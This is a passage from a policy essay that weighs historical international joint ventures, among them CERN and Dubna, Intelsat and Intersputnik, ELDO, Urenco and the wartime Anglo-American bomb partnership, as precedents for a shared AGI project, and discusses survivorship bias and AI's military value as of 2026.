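In 1957, scientists suggested exchange visits between CERN and Dubna, but little happened until Nikolai Bogolyubov, a physicist at Dubna, raised the idea again in February 1959. CERN's archives show that all its member states approved the exchanges that December, provided they were reciprocal. Three physicists from Dubna arrived in Geneva on 18 July 1960 for six months. Two worked on theory, and the third helped run CERN's smaller accelerator. Two CERN researchers went to Dubna the following year.

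The Serpukhov accelerator led to a much bigger exchange. CERN's physicists wanted to work at energies that no Western machine could reach, and the Soviet laboratory wanted CERN's equipment for extracting and separating beams of particles. CERN agreed to supply the equipment and send people to teach Soviet staff to use it. COCOM's export controls covered some of the parts, so CERN's managers worked through the list with Swiss officials and asked the European governments and the United States for permission. The Europeans agreed, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar items, and the Soviet laboratory had to find substitutes.

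The first joint experiments at Serpukhov finished by the end of 1968, a few months after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. France, CERN and the United States all wanted access to the best Soviet machine, which the historians call a "competition for collaboration". American exchanges developed more slowly, partly because both superpowers insisted on an exact balance of people and information. The rivalry between the two blocs encouraged some of their cooperation and gave France more room to act independently. A "French village" near Serpukhov housed more than a hundred researchers and their families.

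CERN's connection with Dubna has narrowly survived since 2022. The CERN Council (2022) suspended Dubna's observer status. When CERN later broke with Russia's own institutes, it treated Dubna separately because Dubna is an international organisation. In June 2024 the Council considered ending the cooperation altogether, but the proposal did not get the necessary two-thirds majority. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and that only Hungary clearly opposed the break.

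Dubna is also less international than it was in 1956. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees. Ukraine's delegate to CERN says that some of the research there has military uses. Supporters of Dubna's exchange with CERN want to preserve contact for after the war, but CERN's spokesman called the relationship symbolic. The two laboratories cannot start new joint projects, and only scientists already involved may take part, so contact will shrink as they retire.

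### Intersputnik

The United States invited the Soviet Union to join Intelsat in 1964, on terms it was unlikely to accept. Moscow objected to basing votes on investment and use, which would have given it only 0.5% of the vote, a third of what it needed for its own seat on the governing committee.

The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) lists two more Soviet objections. Intelsat's founders wanted a single worldwide system, which seemed to leave no place for the Soviet Union's own satellites. They also admitted only members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. That excluded China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam.

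In April 1967 the Soviet government proposed Intersputnik to its allies, with one vote for each member. The sponsors presented the plan at a UN space conference in Vienna in August 1968 and invited every country to join. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, one of the sponsors, embarrassed them almost immediately. According to the United Nations' *Agreement on the establishment of the "Intersputnik" international system* (1973), the members concluded the treaty in Moscow on 15 November 1971.

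The CIA did not think equal voting would matter much. Intersputnik had its headquarters in Moscow, and only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. CIA analysts said they would be surprised if anyone but a Soviet official became director general. They may have been biased against a Soviet project, but Dubna's history supports their view. In both organisations the Soviet Union could give its allies equal votes at little risk because it controlled the equipment.

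Intersputnik had a treaty before it had a working system. In May 1972 Intelsat had 83 members, seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations. Intersputnik had nine members, most of which had not begun to build ground stations, and the Soviet Union was still testing the type of satellite it planned to use.

The Soviet Union launched Molniya-1, its first communications satellite, in April 1965, the same month as Intelsat's Early Bird. But the Molniya satellites followed long elliptical orbits that gave good coverage only of the northern hemisphere. Intersputnik needed geostationary satellites to serve most of Africa, Asia and South America. Soviet officials had spoken of launching one in December 1970, but they had not done so by May 1972.

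The CIA also thought so many ground stations were hard to justify on economic grounds, because eastern Europe had little international traffic. It expected the members to use them mainly for exchanging television programmes. The system would also give the Soviet armed forces better communications with their commanders in eastern Europe, so it had some value to Moscow even if it attracted few customers. Forethought's history of Intelsat says that Intersputnik "remained tiny" by comparison.

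The two systems were never fully separate. When the superpowers modernised the hotline between Washington and Moscow, they agreed to use both, with the Soviet Union building a ground station for Intelsat's satellites and the United States building one for Molniya. They drafted the agreement so that the Soviet government would not have to deal formally with Intelsat. Soviet officials also asked whether they could use the Intelsat station's spare capacity commercially. A United Nations treaty record shows that communist Vietnam told the depositary of the Intelsat treaty in May 1978 that it would keep its membership. The Soviet Union joined Intelsat shortly before it broke up in 1991.

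Intersputnik outlived the Soviet Union by becoming more like Intelsat. Under the later rules in its *Accord d'exploitation*, members' telecommunications organisations pay into a share capital and hold percentage shares. By its fiftieth anniversary, Intersputnik had admitted Somalia as its 26th member, and it now sends observers to the assemblies of Intelsat's successor body and Eutelsat.

### Why the two rivalries turned out differently

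CERN and Dubna could both succeed because each published its results. A discovery at Dubna might lower CERN's prestige a little, but CERN's physicists could use it as soon as it was published. The laboratories were also nearly equal, and each usually had a machine or an instrument that the other lacked, which helped them cooperate. They did less harm than one might expect of Cold War rivals, although Wang's career shows that an institute for peaceful physics could still train people for weapons work.

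Intelsat and Intersputnik competed for customers, but the rivalry stayed mild because the Soviet side was weak. If Moscow had been able to offer worldwide service in 1970, governments that disliked Intelsat's voting rules would have had an alternative, and Intelsat might have had to give up American control sooner or cut its prices. Intersputnik's history is therefore weak evidence of how one bloc's venture would fare against a strong competitor.

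It is also unclear how much the Western ventures caused the Soviet ones. Vannikov's proposal was a direct answer to CERN, and the CIA called Intersputnik a counter to Intelsat. But the Soviet Union had its own reasons for building accelerators and Molniya satellites, and would probably have built them anyway. CERN and Intelsat gave it a reason to organise its allies around them.

### A rival that was nearly equal

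China has already organised a group of countries around AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In November, the Chinese foreign ministry said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify the agreement (Yicai, *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). The founding members include Russia, Iran, Vietnam, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no G7 country. WAICO works outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

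WAICO's priorities are helping countries develop AI skills, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. None of these involves building a frontier model together, so WAICO is not a "Dubna for AI". It also cannot be a reaction to a Western AGI project, because nobody has started one. SESEC sees it as part of a longer effort to create an alternative to existing rules.

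Most of its members have little AI technology of their own, so SESEC asks whether they will have real influence or simply adopt Chinese standards. The CIA had similar doubts about Intersputnik. But China has far more to offer than the Soviet Union had in 1972. Chinese developers are only months behind the leading American companies, and they give away strong models.

This would make MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" harder to enforce. Its main penalty for countries that break the limits on training is exclusion from AI-related trade, but those countries could turn to China, which would have its own reasons to stay outside. The Soviet Union rejected Intelsat partly because it would have had so little influence. China would also be in a weak minority under MacAskill's voting rules, and it would be giving up a much stronger position.

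Competition from China might also lead the Western project to offer other countries better terms, much as fear of Soviet competition made American officials want Intelsat to serve developing countries. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia could gain from having two suppliers, as France did from working with two groups of physicists.

The danger is that two nearly equal projects would race, and neither would have the long lead that MacAskill and Brundage are counting on. If a Chinese project were six months behind, the Western one could pause for at most six months before China caught up, unless China paused too. Pooling Western companies might lengthen the lead for a while, but it might also persuade the Chinese government to pool its own companies, much as CERN helped persuade the Soviet government to set up Dubna.

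Near equality would at least give each side something to learn from the other. The two projects could copy the reciprocal visits that CERN's members approved in 1959 by sending researchers to each other's laboratories for six months to work on safety tests that both sides intended to publish. They would need stricter limits than CERN did, to stop visitors from copying model weights or learning how to train a better model.

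## Are CERN, ITER and Intelsat a fair sample?

Writers on AI mostly cite joint ventures that governments founded and kept going, and seldom mention those that failed or never began. This survivorship bias makes joint ventures look more reliable than they are, and it can make a feature of the surviving ventures look useful when it does nothing.

An invented example illustrates both problems. Suppose governments propose 40 ventures, found 15 of them, and 5 of those succeed. A writer who cites only the 5 sees no failures, although only one in eight proposals succeeded. Suppose also that half the proposals involved a small group of countries and half a large one.

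| Invented figures | Small group | Large group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Founded | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Succeeded | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Four of the five successes started with small groups, but small groups did better only at getting ventures founded. They founded 60% of their proposals, against 15% for large groups. Once founded, a venture had a one in three chance of success whatever the size of the group. A government that already had many partners on board would therefore gain nothing by dropping some of them.

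A joint venture has to be founded and then last long enough to do its job. Intelsat did both, but the agency proposed in the Baruch Plan was never founded. Comparing the two is unfair to the Baruch Plan unless one also counts the other joint ventures that governments discussed but never founded, and nobody seems to have counted them. The Simon Institute's catalogue of "CERN for AI" schemes, most of them still proposals, suggests that many such ideas never get past the proposal stage.

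### Three missing cases

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) formally began in 1964, the same year as Intelsat, and all seven of its members also belonged to Intelsat. It was supposed to give Europe its own heavy rocket, called Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, a missile it had given up as a weapon. France built the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy a test satellite. Belgium and the Netherlands provided ground equipment, and Australia the launch site.

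Each government controlled its own part of the rocket and chose its own contractors. ELDO's staff had very little power over the design or the money (Krige and Russo, *Reflections on Europe in Space*, 1994). Edoardo Amaldi, one of CERN's founders, warned in December 1961 that it would be difficult to match "three stages and the satellite made in four different countries", and that American progress would make the rocket obsolete by the time it was ready.

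In June 1966 a British minister told Parliament that ELDO's estimated cost had already risen from £70 million to £158 million (Hansard, 1966). Britain was paying 38.8% of this, or about £61 million. One member of Parliament complained that an earlier minister had raised the British share from 25% in a desperate effort to attract partners. ELDO's budget eventually reached almost four times the original estimate.

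All five tests of the complete Europa I rocket failed, and Britain and Italy withdrew, as CNES's *Europa 2 (1971)* recounts. Its successor, Europa II, flew once, on 5 November 1971, and exploded after two and a half minutes. According to Badenoch's *Europe goes up with a bang*, investigators blamed the way the parts had been joined rather than the parts themselves. A British company had supplied guidance and control units without explaining them properly, and the German team that installed them did not know how they worked.

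ELDO's members abandoned their Europa rocket in 1973 without having put a satellite into orbit. Krige nevertheless thinks "failure" is too simple a description. France had learned from ELDO how not to manage a big project, and it took charge of the next rocket, Ariane. According to CNES, engineers based Ariane's first stage on one planned for a later version of Europa, and Ariane took off from Europa's old launch site. But Ariane first flew in 1979, fifteen years after ELDO began.

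The Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, had a single manager and a single site but lacked partners. President Reagan approved it in 1987, and the government chose a site in Texas the next year. It would have reached nearly three times the energy of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. American officials hoped for about $1.7 billion from abroad, mainly from Japan, but Japan never committed itself. India promised $50 million. Meanwhile, the estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion.

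The end of the Cold War and pressure to cut the federal deficit contributed to the cancellation. But the United States had also asked other countries to help pay for a machine it had already designed and decided to build on its own territory. CERN's founders agreed on each country's share in their treaty, before they built the main accelerators.

The third case, the Enterprise, exists in law but has never mined anything. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it in 1982 to mine metals from the deep seabed for the benefit of all countries. Companies seeking to mine would have to set aside sites for it and sell it their technology on fair terms. Governments would lend it half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee loans for the rest. Estimates put the cost of such a mine at around $1 billion or more.

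The United States and other industrial countries objected to financing the Enterprise, which would compete with their own companies. In 1994 a further agreement removed the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to pay for the first mine. The Enterprise has never mined, partly because demand was weak. No company mined the deep seabed commercially in the following thirty years either. But governments had also founded the Enterprise on paper without settling who would pay for it, and the founders of an AGI project that promised benefits to everyone could make the same mistake.

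These three cases show that joint ventures don't always work, and some joint nuclear ventures have failed too. But the three were included only because they failed, so they can't show how often joint ventures fail. Estimating that rate requires larger samples.

### How often do international organisations die?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, examined 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, after an average of 23 years. She counted only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

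That definition covers CERN and Intelsat but excludes many of the cases that matter here. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, just too late to be included. Airbus is excluded because it was a partnership of companies, the Super Collider because it was a national project, and the Enterprise because it is part of a larger organisation. The definition also excludes proposals that governments never carried out, so the 39% figure applies only to the second filter.

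An organisation's death does not always mean that it failed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 61 of the dead organisations had formal successors and another 40 had merged with or joined other bodies. Only about a fifth of all 561 organisations were dissolved, expired or became inactive without a formal successor. She lists ELDO, which had failed, among the mergers because it became part of the European Space Agency in 1975. ESRO, its sister organisation for space science, had worked and had launched a series of satellites, but it also counts as dead because it merged into the same agency.

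Forty-seven organisations, about one in twelve, died within ten years of their founding, a lower rate than the headline figure. This rate may be more relevant to an AGI project, which might do its most important work in its first decade.

The type of organisation also matters. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, technical and scientific organisations were about 40% less likely to die at any given time than economic ones, other things being equal. If one counts only deaths without a successor or merger, security organisations were nearly four times as likely to die as technical ones. Two of 19 technical organisations died during the First World War or the decade after it, compared with both security organisations. Many of the long-term survivors did useful but politically harmless work, such as standardising postal rates or road signs. An AGI project would do technical work, but governments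 would care about it for security reasons, so CERN's low risk of dying is probably a poor guide to the project's.

*The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, although 21 major ones have died since 1815. A project on the scale that MacAskill or Leicht proposes would certainly be major, which may offer some reassurance. But governments may keep an expensive organisation alive because closing it is awkward, whether or not it achieves anything.

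### Alive, dead or inactive

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to distinguish organisations that work from those that merely survive. She studied 70 organisations that had a secretariat and were meant to create free trade among their members. About 52% were alive, 38% were "zombies" and 10% were dead. These shares combine observations from many years between 1948 and 2013, and an organisation could move between categories.

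An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted. The model uses the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language or border. A zombie still operated, but its members traded less than predicted. The Arab Maghreb Union in North Africa became a zombie in 1994 and counted as alive again in 2013, by which time it had begun to meet again.

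This test does not apply directly to a laboratory or a satellite network, and it is imperfect even for trade, because members might trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation. Still, output has to be measured separately from survival. ELDO's engineers kept building and launching rockets, so it was never a zombie in the ordinary sense, but it survived for nearly a decade without producing anything that worked.

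In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray sorts organisations into four categories: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. She compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past, which can help distinguish a temporary slump from a lasting one. The change category would suit organisations such as Intelsat, which its members privatised.

### How often do big projects go over budget?

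A joint venture can also survive but deliver late and far over budget. *The Iron Law of Megaproject Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2017) studies projects that typically cost at least $1 billion and take many years. Nine out of ten go over budget, often by up to 50% after inflation. Flyvbjerg found no improvement over the 90 years for which he has comparable data.

Flyvbjerg also estimates that only about one megaproject in a thousand is a success, by which he means that it keeps to its budget and schedule and delivers the promised benefits. This is arithmetic, not a count. About one project in ten meets each target, and he multiplies the three chances together:

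0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The one-in-a-thousand figure is correct only if the three targets are independent, and they aren't. Flyvbjerg reports that each year of delay is associated with about 4.6 percentage points of extra cost overrun. If the same projects always met all three targets, the success rate would be one in ten. The true rate must be between zero and one in ten, and is probably well above one in a thousand. Even so, he and his colleagues have not found enough successes for a large statistical study.

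His examples of megaprojects include particle accelerators and new aircraft, so his subject covers CERN and Airbus. But most of his evidence comes from railways, dams, tunnels and computer systems, and few of those projects had several governments in charge. International ventures could do worse because they have more partners to satisfy, or better if a treaty protects their funding from yearly politics. The figures for computer systems may be the most relevant to AI. About one in six large computer projects goes far over budget, by an average of 200%.

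A project that goes over budget can still be worthwhile. ITER could cost several times its first estimate and still teach its members how to build a fusion reactor. For an AI project, though, delays would matter more than cost overruns.

### Did the survivors do what their founders wanted?

CERN achieved its founders' main aim, which was to give European physicists machines as good as the American ones. Airbus also achieved its main aim of creating a European company that could compete with Boeing, although it took twenty years to make a profit.

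ITER has passed the first filter but not the second. Its reactor is not yet working, so anyone who counts it as a success is judging it by how long it has lasted.

Intelsat is harder to judge because its members wanted different things. Forethought argues that early Intelsat broadly achieved its aims of quick global coverage, market dominance and American influence in developing countries. Intelsat clearly achieved the first two, but the third is doubtful because American films, music and television had many other ways to spread.

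All three were mainly American aims. European governments also wanted work for their own industries, but got little. The founders' single worldwide system didn't last either. By 2001 private companies could do Intelsat's job, so its sale that year doesn't make it a failure. But MacAskill and Hadshar themselves point out that decisions about governing AGI might have extremely long-lasting effects. If members sold an AGI project after 37 years, the buyer might gain far more than the buyer of Intelsat did.

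### What one success can prove

MacAskill and Hadshar have a good reply to the charge of survivorship bias. They call Intelsat a "proof of concept", and one case is enough to prove that something is possible. Intelsat is a counterexample to the claim that governments can never jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value, however many other projects failed as ELDO did. Most of the lessons MacAskill and Hadshar draw are similarly modest. For example, they say that weighted voting "can be politically feasible", and Intelsat's history is enough to establish that.

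They go further in the same report for Forethought, calling Intelsat a "particularly feasible" model. One success cannot support a claim about likelihood. They also argue that an Intelsat for AGI would be easier for Washington to accept because it would leave the United States with most of the control. This argument doesn't depend on the sample, but it concerns only the first filter, whether a project can be founded, and a project that passes it may still be hard to run.

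An existence proof also covers only relevantly similar cases. The United States was far ahead of its partners when it founded Intelsat. ELDO's members were trying to catch up in the same industry at the same time, and they failed. Intelsat is therefore better evidence for a project led by the country with the best AI than for one in which middle powers try to catch up. Airbus is a better precedent for that second kind of project.

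In the invented example, governments might sensibly back a proposal with a one in eight chance of success if success would be valuable enough and failure would do little harm. ELDO's failure cost money and left behind a launch site that France could use. But an AGI project that collapsed halfway might leave the host state with a powerful model in its data centres and no partners to share control of it.

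### What separates the successes from the failures?

ESRO is a useful comparison with ELDO because it began in the same year and shared most of the same large members. Its own engineers supervised each spacecraft as a whole, while companies built it under contract. Krige and Russo report that governments also capped ESRO's spending at about $306 million for its first eight years. ESRO put its satellites into orbit even though its members quarrelled too. Spain and Denmark threatened to leave because their companies won too few contracts, and Italy refused to help pay for one pair of satellites.

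The comparison is imperfect because ESRO had the easier job, since it could use American rockets while ELDO had to build one. Still, Gray found something similar among trade organisations. Those whose staff had more freedom to act were more likely to be alive, and so were those with headquarters in more attractive cities. She uses a city's attractiveness as a sign of how easily an organisation could recruit good people.

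The table applies two simple tests to the ventures discussed so far. It lists ITER separately from the successes and failures because ITER's result is still unknown.

| Venture | Main funding agreed early? | One body in charge of the whole design? | Result by its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Intelsat | Yes | Yes | Mostly a success |
| ESRO | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Airbus | Yes | Mostly | Success |
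| ITER | Yes | Only partly | Unfinished |
| ELDO | Yes | No | Failure |
| Super Collider | No | Yes | Failure |
| Enterprise | No | No | Never operated |

All four successes have both features and none of the three failures does, but such patterns are easy to find in a set this small. If a coin toss decided whether each venture had some irrelevant feature, the chance that the feature would separate successes from failures perfectly would be 2 in 128, or 1 in 64. Someone who tried twenty such features would have a 27% chance of finding at least one that did. Combining features in pairs, as this table does, makes a chance match more likely. The entries are also judgements by people who already know the results, and Airbus could easily have got a "No" in the third column if it had failed.

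Some features that writers on AI argue about are not consistently linked to success in these cases. Intelsat had weighted votes and a dominant member, CERN had neither, and both worked. The cases therefore give little reason to think that the voting rule decides whether a venture succeeds, though it may decide whether a powerful country joins.

The case for putting one body in charge rests more on what happened inside ELDO and ITER than on the table. Each ELDO team understood its own part of the rocket, but nobody had both the knowledge and the authority to make the parts work together. ITER has had a milder version of this problem. An AI project that divided data, chips and training among its members' laboratories would risk the same problem, while one that hired a single developer, as MacAskill suggests, would avoid much of it.

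## Can a joint venture hold a technology with decisive military value?

A technology has decisive military value if a country could overpower or coerce its rivals by being the only one to have it. The founders of CERN, Intelsat, ITER and Airbus never had to share such a technology. They chose civilian work, and where armed forces had an interest, governments kept the military part separate.

### How the founders kept weapons out

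CERN's Convention rules out military work, a rule that was easy to follow because armies had little use for CERN's field. Decades before governments agreed to share the ITER reactor, they had published the magnetic fusion research it uses, but they kept secret much of the work closest to hydrogen bombs. The Airbus partners built airliners together but built fighters outside Airbus. In 1969 British, West German and Italian companies formed a separate consortium, Panavia, to build the Tornado combat aircraft. Allies can therefore make weapons jointly, but the Tornado didn't give any of them power over the others.

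Intelsat is the hardest of these cases because armed forces badly wanted satellites. According to Forethought, militaries expected satellites to work better than existing links in remote areas and perhaps to survive a nuclear attack on the ground stations. The US Defense Department was willing to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages, for which it built its own system. It launched that system's first seven satellites in June 1966, fourteen months after Intelsat's Early Bird. American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat, as an international organisation, to get technical information from military systems.

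Intelsat could keep civilian and military uses separate because the military could have its own satellites. A general-purpose AI model is harder to divide, since the same weights can be used to plan deliveries for a factory or an army. Bostrom points out that AGI could help with logistics, drones, weapons research and cyberattacks even if nobody had designed it for war. He adds that very fast economic growth in one country could by itself upset the military balance.

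### AI's military value in 2026

The US government already restricts some AI models on national security grounds. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the government had not explained its concern in detail (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).

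Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and institutions (The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026)).

A similar order to the developer behind an international AGI project would shut out every researcher from the other member countries, whatever rights the treaty gave them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the original order by letter. The government did not need a new law to issue it.

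The main military worry so far is hacking. In June 2026, intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement on AI-powered cyberattacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies made a similar prediction in an open letter that listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Companies that sell AI and security have a commercial interest in such warnings, but they also restricted their own products. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers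 ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

Cryptography affects military power more directly, because governments and armies use it to protect their messages. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

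The next discoveries did affect systems in use, and the companies handled them very differently. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

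VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the government asked AI companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of the companies did. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. VandeHei also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

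These discoveries have some military value, but it isn't decisive. British and American officials saw no immediate threat to the public, and a country that could read some of its rivals' messages would still have to defeat their armies. But the civilian company that made the discoveries told its own government first. MacAskill wants his international project to hire a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. If that company did the same, the other members might have to wait for Washington to tell them what their own project had found.

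### The Anglo-American bomb partnership

The closest precedent for sharing a decisive weapon is the British and American partnership that built the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and they were in some ways ahead of the Americans. President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, but the British government responded coolly. By the end of 1942 the American project was much larger. In January 1943 its managers cut off most of the exchange of information, and Britain had to ask to be let back in.

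Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties unless both consented. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the joint work.

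The Quebec Agreement contained no procedure for leaving. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill added a secret note saying that full cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. But the uranium and plutonium plants were in the United States. About two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos and learned how to design a bomb, while the Americans kept them away from the reactors that produced plutonium.

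The consent rule was followed once, in July 1945, when the British government formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, although by then Britain had little practical chance of preventing it.

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act, ended the partnership. It banned Americans from giving any other country, including Britain, information about atomic weapons or how to produce bomb material. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime promises, because Roosevelt and Churchill had kept them secret.

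Britain still had some bargaining power because it shared control of uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it used that power to get limited technical information, but gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

By then Britain had already decided to build its own weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapons information with allies, but only those that had already made substantial progress by themselves. Britain and the United States signed a new agreement that July, and it is still in force. Britain's bombs weren't the only reason for this cooperation, because the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington keener to work with allies on science.

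### The fleet that NATO never built

NATO's proposed Multilateral Force was meant to give allies a share in nuclear weapons without giving any of them a bomb. The United States first suggested it in December 1960. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Participating countries would own the fleet jointly, and each ship would have a crew from several countries so that no government could take a ship home and use it alone.

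Washington hoped this would satisfy West Germany, which had promised not to make nuclear weapons but might not accept a junior position forever. The United States would have kept the warhead designs secret and retained a veto over firing the missiles.

The veto made the fleet a poor bargain for its other members. They would have paid for ships and faced the risks of having nuclear missiles, but could not have fired the missiles unless the United States agreed. But without the veto, the allies would have gained a nuclear force that the United States could not restrain, which would have alarmed the Soviet Union and many Americans.

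France refused to take part, Britain was unenthusiastic, and President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964. An American destroyer sailed with a mixed NATO crew for about a year and a half, which suggested that mixed crews were workable, but the members never solved the problem of control.

NATO settled for a Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies discuss policy while the United States keeps control of its warheads. Founders of an AGI project with an American majority would have to ask how much control their own votes gave them. MacAskill's voting rules offer them more than the Multilateral Force offered NATO allies, because four founders could block a deployment, while only the United States was certain of a veto over the fleet.

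### Urenco and the stolen centrifuges

Urenco is the best evidence that a joint venture can handle a technology closely tied to weapons. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded it under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. It enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast to separate out the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need.

The three governments supervise Urenco through a committee that must decide unanimously, so each can block the transfer of technology to another country. They promised not to use the venture to make weapons, and international inspectors check its plants. A member could withdraw after the first ten years. All three governments had access to the secret designs, and none withdrew to build a bomb.

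Urenco's members had little reason to use the joint venture to make material for bombs. Britain already had nuclear weapons and other sources of bomb material, while West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and relied on American protection. Urenco therefore shows that a joint venture can hold a dangerous technology when its members have already settled who may have the weapon, but the leading countries in AI have not settled this.

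Urenco's centrifuge secrets got out through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for none of the partner governments. In 1972 he joined a Dutch laboratory that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent sixteen days at the Almelo site helping to translate secret German centrifuge documents. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and used what he had taken to start its enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

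Pakistan still needed years to build factories, buy special materials and make the centrifuges work, whereas someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only chips to run it.

### When does a leader stay?

A simple condition helps explain why Urenco lasted and the wartime partnership did not. Let G be the total gains from the joint project and s the leader's share of them. Let V be the value to the leader of having sole control, and C the cost of breaking away, including lost trade, supplies and alliances. The leader stays as long as

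sG > V − C

The following numbers are invented and have no unit. In the low-stakes case, a satellite network is worth 100 to its members together, and the leader receives 60 of that. The leader could gain 80 by running the network alone but would lose 30 by breaking away. It stays because leaving would bring it only 50.

The leader would still stay in the joint venture if every amount were a hundred times larger. High stakes become a problem when the penalties for leaving grow more slowly than the gains. Allies can stop selling chips or close their markets, but they cannot make those penalties a hundred times worse when AI becomes a hundred times more valuable. The high-stakes case therefore assumes that the gains are a hundred times larger and the penalties only ten times larger.

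| | Satellite network | AI project, commercial value only | AI project with decisive military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gains (G) | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Leader's share (sG) | 60 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Value of sole control (V) | 80 | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Cost of breaking away (C) | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| Value of leaving (V − C) | 50 | 7,700 | 12,700 |
| Result | Stays | Leaves | Leaves |

If the technology had only commercial value, the members could keep the leader in the venture by raising its share of the joint gains from 60% to just over 77%. Once military value is included, even a 100% share would not be enough, because leaving is worth more to the leader than all the joint gains. Leaving would give it the power to coerce the other members, which they cannot offer as part of its share.

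The condition fits the bomb partnership fairly well. During the war, British scientists helped the Americans build the bomb sooner, so sharing was worthwhile. By 1946 the United States had the plants, the bombs and most of the experts, and Britain could do little to punish it for ending the cooperation. By 1958 the Soviet Union and Britain both had hydrogen bombs, so excluding Britain no longer protected a monopoly.

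But in the model, the leader is one person who weighs everything at once. In 1946 Congress broke the promise a president had made, and most of its members didn't know the promise existed. An AI treaty would be safer in this respect if legislatures approved it publicly. A leader might also care about its reputation or principles, which the model can include only as part of what the leader would lose by leaving. Above all, nobody knows the value of sole control, and a government's guess will depend on whether it expects an intelligence explosion.

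### Would it help to admit only intelligence allies?

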